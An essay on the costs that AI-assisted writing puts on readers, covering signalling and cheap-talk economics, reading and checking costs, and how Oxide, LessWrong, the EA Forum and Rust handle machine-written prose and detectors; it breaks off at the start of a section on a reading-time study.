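# AI-assisted writing and its cost to readers: the evidence on effort as a signal

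## What a text costs its reader and what it shows about its writer

AI-assisted writing is text that a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes prose on request) has drafted, expanded or reworded for a person who sends it as their own. It appears in office memos, job applications, research papers, software bug reports and letters of apology. The writer spends a few minutes instead of an hour, but readers may spend longer understanding the text or checking whether they can rely on it. They also lose a clue to the writer's effort, because people have long treated careful prose as evidence that somebody took trouble, and a program can now produce prose that looks careful with almost no effort from the writer.

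A manager has to tell twelve colleagues that the firm will change its expenses software on the first of March. She gives a model the date and asks it to mention the training session. It produces a page and a half with headings, a paragraph of reasons, a list of benefits, a timeline, and a sentence asking staff to settle outstanding claims before the switch. The memo reads well, and she skims it and sends it. Twelve people now have to go through a page and a half to find one date, and at least one of them wonders whether the sentence about outstanding claims is the manager's instruction or something the model added because memos of this kind usually have one. The example raises the questions of whether the group saved time overall and what colleagues can still conclude from a well-made memo about the person who sent it.

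### Counting everyone's minutes

A text can impose three costs on its reader. The reading cost is the time and attention needed to take it in. The checking cost is the time needed to find out whether its content is true, complete and usable, such as the time the colleague spends walking down the corridor to ask about outstanding claims. Workslop, a recent word for AI-generated work content that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task, has a much higher checking cost than its appearance suggests. The sorting cost is the time needed to decide which of many incoming texts deserve attention, including messages the reader ends up deleting.

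For one text that everybody on the list reads, the sum is short:

total time = writing time + number of readers × (reading time + checking time)

Sorting time stays out of the formula because it depends on the whole stream of messages and not on any single one.

Suppose the model saves the manager 30 minutes, but each of her twelve colleagues spends three minutes more on the note than they would have spent on one in her own words. The readers lose 36 minutes in total, so the group ends up six minutes worse off. The group would have broken even with ten readers, gained 18 minutes with four, and lost fourteen and a half hours with 300. The manager saves 30 minutes in every case, so she is badly placed to notice the group's loss.

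The group can just as easily save time overall. If the manager asks the model for four sentences, and each of her twelve colleagues finishes a minute sooner than with her usual note, the group saves 42 minutes, including the 30 she saves herself. A longer draft can save as much if it takes each colleague one more minute to read but spares them two minutes of working out which claims the change affects. Editing also helps, since a minute of her editing reduces the group's total time if it spares each of the twelve readers more than five seconds. If she uses ten of her 30 saved minutes to cut the draft until it takes her colleagues no more time than her own note would have, the group still saves 20 minutes. The arithmetic is the same whoever or whatever produced the first draft.

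These numbers are invented, and the formula is crude. It treats everyone's minutes as equally valuable and leaves out both what readers gain from a better text and the harm a wrong instruction does them a month later. Some readers skim the memo or ask a model for the gist, which saves them time but makes them more likely to miss the date. Still, the formula weighs the writer's gain against the readers' loss, and people seem to do something similar in face-to-face talk without thinking about it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare a conversation to a piano duet, in which two people have to coordinate both what they play and when. AcaWiki's *Grounding in communication*, a summary of that chapter, gives their principle of "least collaborative effort": partners try to limit the total work they do to understand each other. A speaker who rambles gets a puzzled look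 or a question within seconds, while the sender of a memo gets no such response, or gets one the next day from one person out of twelve.

### When writing gets cheap and checking does not

Before spending time checking a text, a reader decides whether to check it at all. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this choice for research papers. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore the paper and get nothing, trust it and risk the damage if it is wrong, or make the effort to verify it and use it only if it holds up. Verifying is better than ignoring when the expected value of a correct result outweighs the effort of checking, and better than trusting when the expected damage from an error outweighs that effort. So readers check only papers by authors with intermediate reputations.

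In Kuhle's diagrams, a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one does damage of 2. If the burden of checking is 0.2 on the same scale, readers verify authors whose reputation lies between 0.2 and 0.9, trust those above and ignore those below. If it is 0.5, they verify only authors between 0.5 and 0.75. If it is two thirds, they verify nobody, and simply trust authors whose reputation is above two thirds and ignore the rest.

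When papers become easier to write, readers give up more to check each one, even if a check takes as long as before, because more papers compete for the same amount of attention. Readers verify the same number of papers while the total grows, so the share they verify falls toward zero. They skip papers by unknown authors and read those by famous authors without checking them.

The result runs in reverse if AI cuts the attention needed for a check proportionally faster than it cuts the cost of writing. Then the band widens, and readers look at outsiders again and stop waving insiders through. Which race is on probably varies with the kind of text. A model can help a reader confirm a citation or rerun a calculation. It cannot settle whether the manager really wants those claims in before March, because only she knows. (Kuhle sets the attention needed merely to use a paper at zero, so the model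 covers checking and leaves out the page and a half that everyone has to wade through.)

In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) argues that the human receiver becomes the bottleneck as sending gets cheap. Senders know what is in their messages and receivers do not, so a higher cost of sending shifts the screening to senders, who are better equipped to do it. When the cost starts out low, raising it benefits most receivers, though not all. Old proposals for e-mail postage follow the same logic, since a charge of about a penny per message would be trivial for someone sending five messages but ruinous for someone sending five million.

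The labour of writing used to be evidence of a writer's seriousness, though nobody designed it to be. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, describes authorship as having been "a costly signal of seriousness". Peer review, citation and the prestige of journals all relied on a plausible paper taking a lot of work to produce. The paper argues that AI has greatly reduced that work but has reduced the work of verification much less.

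### Polish as a signal

A costly signal is an action that shows a hidden quality because it is less costly for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. The idea comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer who cannot observe ability before hiring could learn about it from an applicant's education, even if education taught nothing useful. Employers set wages according to what they believe about each level of schooling, and applicants decide how much schooling to get at those wages. After hiring, employers find out who was productive and revise their beliefs. The market settles when hiring results keep confirming those beliefs. For schooling to be informative, it has to cost able people less, in money, time or misery. Otherwise all applicants face the same wages and costs, and choose the same amount of schooling.

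In Spence's example, one group has a productivity of 1 and the other of 2, and a given amount of education costs the more productive group half as much. Any educational requirement between 1 and 2 units then separates the two groups perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to prose. Readers can see how polished a text is, but not how able its writer is. Suppose that being thought able is worth 6 units of effort to any writer, that each unit of polish takes an able writer 1 unit of effort and a less able writer 3, and that readers assume anyone who reaches 4 units of polish is able. An able writer spends 4 units of effort to gain 6, so they polish the text. A less able writer would have to spend 12 for the same gain, so they send something plain. Readers judge both correctly and keep their rule. This is a separating outcome, in which people with and without the quality send different signals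 and receivers can tell them apart.

Any level of polish between 2 and 6 units separates able writers from less able ones. Below 2 units, the less able writer can imitate the able one for less than the gain of 6, so both polish. This is a pooling outcome, in which everybody sends the same signal and readers learn nothing from it. Above 6 units, the able writer gives up too. For a general gain G and unit costs a (able) and b (less able), the levels that separate the two are those between G/b and G/a.

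What AI does to the signal depends on what it does to the two costs.

| Case | Unit cost, able writer | Unit cost, less able writer | Levels that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 3 | 2 to 6 |
| AI makes the costs equal | 1 | 1 | none |
| AI cuts both costs tenfold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 to 60 |
| AI cuts both and narrows the gap | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 to 12 |

If polish takes both writers the same effort, every level under 6 attracts both and every level over 6 attracts neither. Writers may still polish their text, though. Spence found that a requirement can survive after it stops conveying information, because nobody wants to be the one who skips it. If half of all writers are able, readers who have learned that polished writers are a mix of able and less able will value them at 3, halfway between 0 and 6, and will still assume that anyone who sends plain text is worth 0. Each writer then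 has reason to put effort worth up to 3 into polish that doesn't show ability.

The row for the tenfold cut is the more surprising one. Readers can still sort writers by polish, but at levels ten times as high. If they used to look for 4 units, they now look for 40, and the able writer still puts in 4 units of effort. So the theory predicts longer and more elaborate texts wherever AI helps everyone in the same proportion. If each unit of polish is something the reader has to read, such as another section, another worked example, or another paragraph on why the applicant admires the firm, then readers take in ten times as much to learn the same fact about the writer.

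This escape requires room for more polish. Spelling cannot be better than correct, and a cover letter has a customary length. If polish stops at 10 units, the less able writer can reach that limit with an effort of 3 for a gain of 6, and so always will. Spence describes a similar case: if education came only in amounts of one or three units, one would be too little to distinguish the able, and three would not be worthwhile for them. Kartik gets a related result in a model where misrepresentation has a downside for the sender. Nearly everyone claims to be better than they are, and some senders bunch together on the highest messages however large that downside is.

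Writers do not necessarily lose when a signal disappears. Raising the requirement from 3 units to 5 does not sort people any better, and Spence points out that the extra effort is wasted. In his example, where the two groups are equal in size, everyone would prefer a world without the signal, including the able. Any harm comes from worse matches between people and jobs, or between readers and texts. Spence adds that this harm can be judged only against the other available means of sorting.

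Polish is partly display, but it also makes texts easier to read, and Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, tries to model both effects together. Some invented numbers illustrate the first of the paper's two models. Suppose reading a message takes effort worth 4 to the reader. A valuable message is worth 6, a worthless one is worth nothing, and 60 per cent are valuable, so the average message is worth 3.6 and the reader opens none of them. Senders can put in effort to make a message easier, which reduces the reading effort to 3. If only the senders of valuable messages care enough to do this, the reader opens just the easy messages and gains 3 on each, or 1.8 per message sent. Now suppose AI makes this so easy that every sender does it. The reader can no longer tell which messages are valuable, but all of them are easy to read, so the reader does best to open them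 all. The average gain is then 0.6, which is less than 1.8 but better than nothing. In this model, as clear writing takes less effort to produce, the reader gains at first and then, past a certain point, loses part of that gain.

Gans's other model leaves out ease and keeps only effort, which the reader sees with some probability. In this model, AI makes effort harder to recognise because any text may now look laborious, so the reader absorbs fewer messages. In one of Gans's worked cases, halving the visibility of effort cuts the chance that a reader detects it to a quarter of its previous level, because senders also try less hard when they expect their effort to go unnoticed.

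There is evidence that polish was a useful guide to writers' ability in at least some markets. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that tailored proposals on a freelance platform worked much as Spence's theory describes until language models arrived. But polish always misled readers about some writers. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, describes a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English that a native speaker writes in one. In the numbers above, she is an able writer with a unit cost of 3. Readers who look for 4 units misjudge her, and a tool that lowers her unit cost to 1 makes their rule more accurate. Fourie expects easy fluency to make polish a worse guide in general but a better one for writers like her.

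A reader might respond by ignoring polish. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) analyse this response for academic journals, where authors divide their effort between substance and presentation and reviewers reward both to some degree. Human review leads authors to do more substantive work than an automated check of technical validity alone would, as long as reviewers do not reward presentation too heavily relative to substance. That limit falls as presentation becomes easier to produce, so a habit of favouring well-written papers can become harmful even if reviewers do not change their behaviour. Committing to ignore presentation therefore becomes more valuable, but it also makes selection somewhat less accurate because reviewers discard whatever information the polish still carried.

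### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call messages that carry no signalling cost cheap talk. Most of what people tell each other is cheap talk, and they believe a good deal of it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when it works with the example of Sally, who is applying to a firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits someone of high ability, and an undemanding one, which an able person would do badly out of boredom. In the first version, Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she is able and suffer in it if she is not. Rayco can believe what she says about her ability, since a lie would land her in the wrong job. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing unless she does something costly to prove it.

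In the cases between these, the parties agree on most things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows more than the receiver and has somewhat different preferences. The sender conveys only a broad range within which the truth lies. If Sally always wants Rayco to think her slightly better than she is, a precise scale is useless, because she would exaggerate every answer and Rayco would discount it. A choice between "strong" and "adequate" can still work, because if she is only adequate, "strong" may overstate her ability by more than she wants. Under the model's assumptions, the receiver learns more when the two sets of preferences are closer.

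This matters for AI-assisted writing because a sender can describe what she did. The manager and her staff both want a painless change of software. If she adds that the date and the training session came from her and that she has not checked the rest, her colleagues can believe her, even though the line takes no effort to write. The same goes for disclosure in general, which means telling the reader that AI was used and sometimes how. An applicant who tells an employer that he wrote every word himself is in the position of the second Sally.

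If listeners treat talk as noise, the speaker has no reason to put anything into it, and the listeners are then right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling, and it is always consistent with rational behaviour. They think it is an absurd prediction where people share a language and an interest, because listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Colleagues who discard everything that looks machine-made never ask that question, and they give the manager one less reason to write carefully next time.

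### Understanding takes two

Employers in Spence's model read a signal instantly, but understanding a real text takes work. Whether that work is worthwhile for the reader depends on what the writer has already done. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2005) treats understanding as a joint product of the sender's and receiver's efforts. In the December 2004 working version, the sender puts in effort x, the receiver puts in effort y, and the probability that the receiver properly understands the message is p = xy.

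If the sender's effort is 0.8 and the receiver's is 0.5, the message gets through 40 per cent of the time. If the sender's effort halves and the receiver's stays the same, the chance drops to 20 per cent. But the receiver will also put in less effort, because each minute of attention now yields half as much understanding. That in turn makes the sender's remaining effort less worthwhile. If starting to read takes some effort in itself, a small decline on one side can lead both to give up abruptly.

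Dewatripont and Tirole illustrate the receiver's position with a new theorem and its thirty-page proof. A reader who has only a minute, knows little mathematics, or has a badly drafted proof can't judge the theorem from the proof. That reader instead considers whether the author could prove such a theorem and whether she would gain from circulating a sloppy argument. Dewatripont and Tirole call this kind of information, which is about the sender rather than the subject, a cue. With more time and skill and a better draft, the reader could use the proof itself as evidence about the theorem.

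Cues about the sender can either encourage reading or replace it. Unfavorable cues lower the attention that the receiver gives to the content. Favorable cues raise it, until the sender looks so trustworthy that the receiver approves the proposal unread. The sender then has no reason to explain anything, and the receiver is worse off than with slightly less trust. This applies to receivers who only have to say yes or no, such as the manager's director, who can sign off the change on cues alone. Receivers who must carry out the plan, such as the staff who have to file their expenses in March, need to understand it, and for them more common interest with the sender is simply better.

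An AI tool that makes clear exposition easier raises the sender's effort, x, and the receiver, expecting to get more out of the text, reads more closely. This follows from Dewatripont and Tirole's result that anything that makes communication easier raises both efforts. But in the basic version of the model, the receiver does not see x before choosing her own effort, y. A colleague who suspects that the memo came out of a two-line prompt has reason to set y near zero, even if the manager spent half an hour reading, checking and correcting the draft, because that work leaves no trace on the page.

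Dewatripont and Tirole also note that managers may flood a board of directors with minor information to distract it from sensitive issues, and that patent attorneys may cite many mildly relevant patents when an examiner is short of time. A sender who wants quick approval cannot just say little, because that looks suspicious. Padding used to take a lot of work, but a language model can now produce it in seconds.

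### Ability, understanding and care

Effort in a text can be evidence of at least three things, and arguments about AI-assisted writing often go wrong by confusing them.

Ability is the general skill that readers look for when deciding whom to hire, fund or publish. This is the case Spence described, in which the reader values the prose only as evidence of that skill.

Understanding is narrower and concerns whether the sender grasps the content of this particular text. In *Bryan Cantrill on LLMs for Writing*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that readers of machine-made prose can no longer assume that the writer understands it, since the writer may not even have read it. Readers then struggle with a passage that doesn't make sense, looking for a meaning that nobody put there, and Cantrill asks why anyone should take longer to read a text than its writer took to produce it. Others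 reply that a sender can also gain understanding by reviewing a draft. Someone who has read a model's draft closely enough to correct it may know the subject as well as someone who typed every sentence, and a reader can find out by asking a question. Fourie takes a position in between, arguing that text has become easy to produce but good judgment is still hard. A person who lets a model frame the problem from the start may end up with a better document but a weaker grasp of the problem. That risk is much lower for someone who first sets out her own account and then delegates the language.

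Care means that the sender thought the recipient worth the trouble. The blogger Johanna Larsson, in *The social contract of writing*, says she spent much of a day on a post and counts those hours as her half of a contract with its readers. A reader might also want proof of such hours for a practical reason. Gans, in *Do we like to read what AI writes?*, ranks several ways of explaining one of his own papers by how much work each took, on the view that more work is a stronger signal that reading is worth the time. Dewatripont and Tirole make a similar argument in a version of their model with two rounds of messages, where a clear first message shows that the sender is motivated and so earns more attention for the second. But their motivated sender has a large stake in getting a yes and, like a salesman, may not care about the recipient.

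Care also differs from ability as a signal because effort can show it even when the effort is equally hard for everyone. Giving up half an hour is about as hard for a thoughtful friend as for a thoughtless one, but the thoughtful friend cares more about the recipient. Suppose the effort of handwriting an apology is 5 for everyone. Someone who values the friendship at 8 will write it, and someone who values it at 3 will not. If the effort falls to 0.5, both will send one, so the apology no longer shows who cares more.

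The three also leave different evidence. An employer eventually sees whether a person hired on the strength of a good letter can do the job, so hiring data can show whether polished writing ever went with ability and whether it still does. A follow-up question can test understanding, so a volunteer who receives a fluent report of a security flaw can ask the sender to explain the bug. An apology has no later result to check and leaves little to ask about, so the recipient has to judge it by the visible effort.

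## Oxide's rule against machine-written prose, and the case for judging the review instead

Bryan Cantrill's complaint about prose that its sender may not have read is also company policy at Oxide Computer, the server maker he co-founded. Oxide's staff settle their conventions in documents called Requests for Discussion, many of them public. In December 2025 Cantrill wrote number 576, on how employees should use language models. Larsson took her idea of a contract between writer and reader from that document.

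Oxide encourages its staff to use models for most things other than prose. They may ask a model to summarise a data sheet, criticise a nearly finished draft, look for a particular kind of bug or write code from scratch, especially code they mean to throw away. Engineers who submit generated code have to review it themselves before asking a colleague to. They should not respond to the colleague's comments by regenerating all the code, because the colleague would then have to start the review again. Management promises not to order anyone to use a model, and asks those who abstain not to criticise colleagues who use one.

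Oxide's guideline is generally not to generate prose with a model, but how strictly it applies depends on what readers expect. E-mails, chat messages and review comments must be written by the person who sends them. A model may write system documentation and detailed replies to tenders if a human verifies them, because readers of such texts expect "correctness, not authorship". The rule is strictest for public writing. Before a blog post is published, it should be classified as entirely human by Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Employees may occasionally have to reword their own sentences to pass, which Cantrill concedes is arguably a weird thing to ask.

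Oxide already judges code and manuals by the sender's review, and asks who wrote the words only for letters and blog posts. Part of its reason is that it selects for writing ability when it hires, so it knows that everyone there can write. That reason doesn't apply to an employer with excellent engineers who struggle in English.

### Fairness, evidence and cost

Cantrill's main argument is that, before language models, readers could presume that the writer had put in "the greater intellectual exertion", which made a difficult passage worth puzzling over. The argument combines a claim about fairness (the writer owes the reader effort), a claim about evidence (effort shows that the writer understands the text) and a claim about readers' time (text without that effort takes longer to deal with). When the text is good, some of these claims can hold while others fail. The four-sentence version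 of the manager's memo about expenses software is an example, supposing that everything in it is right.

Larsson makes the fairness claim in its pure form: a writer who puts in less effort breaks the contract with readers, even if the memo is perfect. But this also counts against anyone who writes quickly. By this measure, a columnist who writes a clear page in twenty minutes gives her readers less than one who spends all day on a muddled page, though readers would still prefer the clear one. Time spent is also an imperfect measure of effort, since Larsson mentions that she watched old movies on television during her own day of writing.

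A better measure compares the writer's effort with the reader's. In *The Effort Economy of Slop*, Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, discusses a definition of slop as something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. He compares it to the self-service checkout, where the shop saves labour by handing it to the customer. The writer's effort has to be compared with each reader's effort, not the total for all readers. If 5,000 people each spend five minutes on a column that took ten hours to write, they spend about 417 hours in total, and by that count almost everything popular is slop. A short memo that took a manager three minutes to prompt and check, and takes each colleague twenty seconds to read, easily passes the test for a single reader.

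Some of the remaining resentment is about honesty. The investor and essayist Paul Graham, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), says he has never knowingly finished an e-mail signed by a human and written by AI, because it "feels like being lied to". That objection applies even when the text is correct, but it should weaken once the sender says how she wrote it. Some readers object more broadly because they want human company. In a discussion on the EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in effective altruism, one participant wants every post to be entirely in its author's own voice and counts the quality of the ideas as only half of what matters there. That is reasonable to want from a forum, though few people want it from a memo about expenses.

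The evidence claim is harder to dismiss. Readers seldom know in advance whether a text is correct, so evidence that its writer understood it is useful to them. The blogger TsviBT makes the most thorough case in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Two identical texts can deserve different responses, TsviBT argues, because a reader wants the writer to stake some reputation on each assertion, to answer questions about it and to revise it as they learn more. A commenter compares a post containing a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture, which anyone can verify by computer, with a post collecting first-person accounts of wartime abuses from veterans in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have produced both, the number would still disprove the conjecture, but the accounts would be worthless. The evidence claim is therefore strongest where readers must take somebody's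 word. The memo falls between these two cases, since the staff could ask the finance department.

Effort may also persuade people to open a text. Gans tested this on his newsletter readers, more or less by accident. He had Claude explain one of his technical papers in the style of the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, and thought he could not have improved on the result. The post drew less reaction than usual. Gans had supplied the idea and approved the text, so he thought the post lacked "proof of work". He compares it to Super Bowl advertising, which persuades viewers partly because it is expensive, and a seller is unlikely to spend so much on a product it expects to fail. The episode comes close to testing whether a correct and readable text is enough to draw readers, and it suggests not. But it was a single post in a borrowed voice, and Gans had only his impression of the response.

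The weakest claim is that machine-written prose burdens readers. A short, correct memo is quick to read, but readers still check it because they can't tell that it is correct. Better evidence about the sender would reduce that checking, and a length limit would remove much of the remaining burden, whoever wrote the text.

### Who answers for the text

The opposing view emphasizes the sender's responsibility. Roth argues in *Cheap Words, Expensive Judgment* that the author is the person who finally signs the conclusion and accepts responsibility for it, no matter who suggested the analogy or spotted the weak point. Mastykarz says in *I care less whether you wrote it* that the useful question to ask a writer is "is this what you think?" He agrees that people often discover what they think by writing, but says conversation can do the same if the writer defends a position against a model's objections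 and sometimes gives it up. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026), Abi Awomosu asks whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of the analysis.

Andy Budd makes the argument from his own working life in *If you can’t be bothered to write it* (2026). When he ran a design firm, he could spend a day or two on an article, and colleagues would restructure it and rewrite weak sections. He has mild dyslexia and valued the help. Now he works alone, so he dictates his thoughts to ChatGPT, has it produce a rough draft and sometimes spends a few hours on several dozen rounds of changes. Politicians have speechwriters and executives have communications teams, so a rule that individuals must write every sentence themselves looks to him like "a defence of access".

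Budd's best-known precedent is ghostwriting, but it is an awkward one. Barack Obama gave his speechwriter Ben Rhodes the argument, the tone and some of the lines, then reworked the drafts until they sounded like him. Few people would say that Obama's speeches were not worth hearing. However, audiences know that presidents have speechwriters, while someone who gets an e-mail from a founder assumes the founder wrote it. Roth contrasts ghostwriting with honest authorship because somebody else makes the final judgement. On Budd's account Obama made that judgement himself, so the two men agree about the principle and disagree about what counts as ghostwriting. Hiring a ghostwriter also costs enough to show that the sender cares about the text, which generating prose for a few pennies does not.

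Dictation seems the easiest kind of AI-assisted writing to defend. A model drafted *The ghost in the machine* (2026), the editor's letter in the March 2026 issue of Scientific American, by transcribing the editor's spoken thoughts and putting them in order. The editor asks whether readers would be as offended if an intern had done the drafting. The comparison is fair up to the point where the model proposed adding a statistic about AI use among researchers. The editor agreed, told it to write that paragraph too, and doesn't mention checking the figure. The letter also says AI tools are improving "at a logarithmic pace", which would mean that their progress is slowing. The editor may have misspoken or the model may have chosen the word, but the editor's review didn't correct it.

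O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, rejects the premise behind such defences, that an idea is finished before anyone writes it down. The thought that comes before a sentence is much vaguer than the sentence later makes it seem. A writer on the discussion site LessWrong had this problem two-thirds of the way through a long series. He had been dictating each post and having Claude clean up the transcript, and he reported no loss of quality. Later he reread the posts, judged them "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence. He mostly blamed his dictation, which had left out too much. He had followed every step on first reading because he already knew the subject. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the sender's review, since the sender is the reader least likely to notice gaps that would confuse a stranger.

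LessWrong's moderators say that models editing a text often add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change its meaning, and that writers overlook the changes. Oxide accepts models as editors but wants them used late, when the draft is already polished and they can leave most of it alone.

The defence is strongest for people writing in a second language. Fourie cites a survey across eight countries in which, among researchers with a single English-language paper, those from countries with weaker English reported a rejection blamed on their language about two and a half times as often as native speakers did. None of the three claims gives a good reason to keep that obstacle. These researchers have made the effort and understand the work, and their readers get through a smooth version faster. The programming-language project Rust lets contributors use machine translation if they disclose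 it, and also welcomes posts in their own language, which readers can translate themselves (Nelson 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*).

### More drafts, the same judge

Review may matter more than this suggests, because a writer can use a model to draft several versions and then choose among them. Fourie treats writing as a search. An author has B hours, and each serious version of the argument takes c hours to draft and s hours to check against the evidence, so she can examine n = B / (c + s) versions and keep the best. If she has forty hours and each version takes seven to draft and one to check, she can examine five. If a model cuts drafting to one hour, she can examine twenty.

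Suppose a version's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best of five versions then averages 83, and the best of twenty averages 95. Even if drafting took no time, there would be time for only forty versions, because each takes an hour to check, and the best of those would average nearly 98.

The gain depends entirely on checking. An author who generates twenty versions and picks one without reading them averages 50, compared with 83 when she drafted slowly and read what she wrote. Checking may also take longer when she didn't write the words, since she has to reconstruct the argument from them. If each check takes three hours, she can examine ten versions and average 91, which is still an improvement. If each takes seven hours, she can examine only five, and her average is 83 again, so she gains nothing by using the model.

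Fourie adds that an author's search may go wrong even when she checks the versions, because reading a generated draft before forming a view may lead her to prefer later versions that resemble it. She could end up polishing the first framing when she meant to test rivals. Fourie admits that nobody has tested this on scholars. He advises the author to set out her own account first, then ask the model for incompatible explanations before improving any of them. He also keeps the search private, saying the author should "generate many, verify carefully and certify one". Readers who receive all twenty versions have to do the checking themselves.

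### The review that nobody sees

Readers cannot tell from the finished text how many versions its author checked, if any. Fourie discloses that he used several models for drafting and revision, and states that he checked the cited claims against their sources and accepts responsibility for any errors, but a careless author could write the same statement in seconds.

Online forums have already tried relying on such statements. LessWrong used to ask anyone who wrote with AI help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to include nothing they had not verified. It also forbade the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice made the rule a ban that moderators enforced unevenly. In March 2026 the moderators replaced it with a rule based on who produced the words. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised now goes into a labelled block, even if a person edited it afterwards.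 Neel Nanda, a researcher who dictates his posts and edits what a model makes of them, objected that the label would lead readers to skip work he had put real effort into. He suggested declaring instead that he stood by the piece as much as if he had written it himself. One person replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call." The moderators nevertheless accepted his posts without the label, and their detector had given the posts a score of zero.

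The EA Forum relied on declarations for longer. Its moderators saw low-effort generated posts that opened by claiming the author had edited them substantially and endorsed every word, while careful users added unnecessary disclosures. By July 2026 readers could learn very little from the declarations, much as the theory of cheap talk would predict, and the forum switched to automatic labels based on Pangram scores. The labels are harder to fake, but they indicate how much of the wording came from a model, not how well anyone reviewed it.

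Defenders of review reply that readers can judge the sender over time. TsviBT describes readers who trust a writer more after the writer has been right and less after the writer has been wrong, which they can do whether or not the writer typed the words. This works well among colleagues but badly for newcomers. One LessWrong moderator would trust mainly people who have written several well-received posts, or obviously could, to use generated text. That is sensible, but it also fits Kuhle's model, which predicts that readers will trust established writers and ignore the rest.

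Furze (2026) ends *AI;DR* by replying with accountability, meaning that the words carry the name of someone willing to answer for them. But willingness is not enough. Price points out in *Assisted authorship* that a first-year law student cannot meaningfully take responsibility for appeal arguments he is unable to evaluate. Price thinks competent people can judge work that is somewhat better than they could produce, which leaves room for useful help, though the reader still has to know who is competent. Cantrill worries that the sender will use the tool as an excuse. The wording that Nielsen (2026) copied in March 2026 in *Using LLMs at Oxide* says that volunteering that a model generated the work amounts to distancing oneself from responsibility for it. Cantrill has since softened this to say that it may happen in some contexts. The change was needed because a manager who says which sentences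 she checked is taking responsibility for those sentences.

The most direct reply is to ask the sender to explain the text, but this also takes up the reader's time, and asking in writing no longer settles much. Nelson reports that some contributors paste a reviewer's comments into a model and paste its answer back, which leaves the reviewer wondering whether a person is there. A conversation would be harder to delegate to a model, but few readers will arrange one over a memo.

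Rust's rules take a different approach, which works without anyone seeing the review. Contributors must disclose generated text and code, though the Rust Project admits that it cannot enforce many of the clauses. The project wants to remove plausible deniability, so that anyone who breaks the rules does so knowingly. This gives people who value their place in the community more to lose by creating a false impression, but it doesn't deter people who post once and leave.

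### Refusing to read

Many readers have stopped looking for evidence of review and just close the page. They call this "AI;DR", short for "AI; didn't read", after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Hugo (2026) found the term in a joke from September 2024, as reported in *Initialism*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. It caught on in February 2026, when a developer applied it to a researcher's long resignation letter. Two days later, a blog post with that title reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. By the next month the term was in Macquarie Dictionary's *Words to watch March 2026* (2026). In August, a post on X consisting of little more than the phrase drew over 16,000 likes.

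The February blog post repeats the fairness claim by asking why anyone should read what somebody else could not be bothered to write. The start-up executive Rick Manelius, whom Marie Boran quotes in *The fight against AI workslop* (2026), describes himself as very much in favour of AI and refuses only text that the sender has not reviewed and edited. His rule would allow Budd's text, provided he could recognise the work Budd had put into it.

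In March 2026, Furze expected readers to sense genuine effort almost every time, whether or not the writer had used AI. By July he thought that readers can't see a writer's skill in using AI, and that they judge the careful writer the same way as the one who pasted a prompt. He compares this to an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, in which people tapped out well-known songs and guessed that listeners would recognise half of them. Listeners recognised 3 out of 120.

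Refusing to read prose that seems machine-written is a reasonable way to save attention if the reader's suspicions are accurate, but suspicions formed by eye mostly aren't. Furze cites early studies in which people told human from machine text at close to chance. Suppose a model drafted 30 of 100 messages, and a reader judging by style catches 60 per cent of those but wrongly suspects 40 per cent of the others. She discards 18 machine-drafted messages and 28 human ones. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of the machine drafts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human ones, she would discard 28 or 29 machine-drafted messages and, on average, less than one human message.

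People disagree about whether detectors are that good. Boran cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven popular detectors flagged 61 per cent of essays by non-native English writers as machine-made. Furze thinks no detector is reliable enough to be the sole judge. But Oxide and the EA Forum's moderators report that Pangram is very rarely wrong in their experience, though neither gives a count. Newer tools may well be much better than those of 2023. Even a perfect detector would give the same result for Budd's text after several dozen rounds of revision as for a first response that nobody had read.

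Mistaken suspicion of AI use falls on people who did nothing wrong. In experiments at Cornell and Stanford that Furze describes, participants read Airbnb host profiles after hearing that AI had written some of them. They put less trust in the profiles they suspected, and they largely agreed about which ones to suspect, but humans had written them all. The Rust project tells its reviewers that "Style is not evidence" and sends doubtful cases to moderators in private. To avoid suspicion, writers are taking out dashes and words that readers associate with chatbots. Some students keep the version history of everything they write, in case a teacher accuses them. That record can show hours of typing, but it would be little help to someone who dictates.

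## A reading-time comparison of 496 articles and their AI rewrites

Reading cost is the easiest to measure of the three costs a text imposes on its reader, because it is reflected in how long the reader looks at the page. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) estimated reading times for 496 news articles and a language model's rewrites of them. On average, the originals would take 117.1 seconds to read and the rewrites 115.6. This small saving is odd if machine-written prose burdens its readers, but the instructions the researchers gave the model explain much of it.

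### Predicting the time spent on each word

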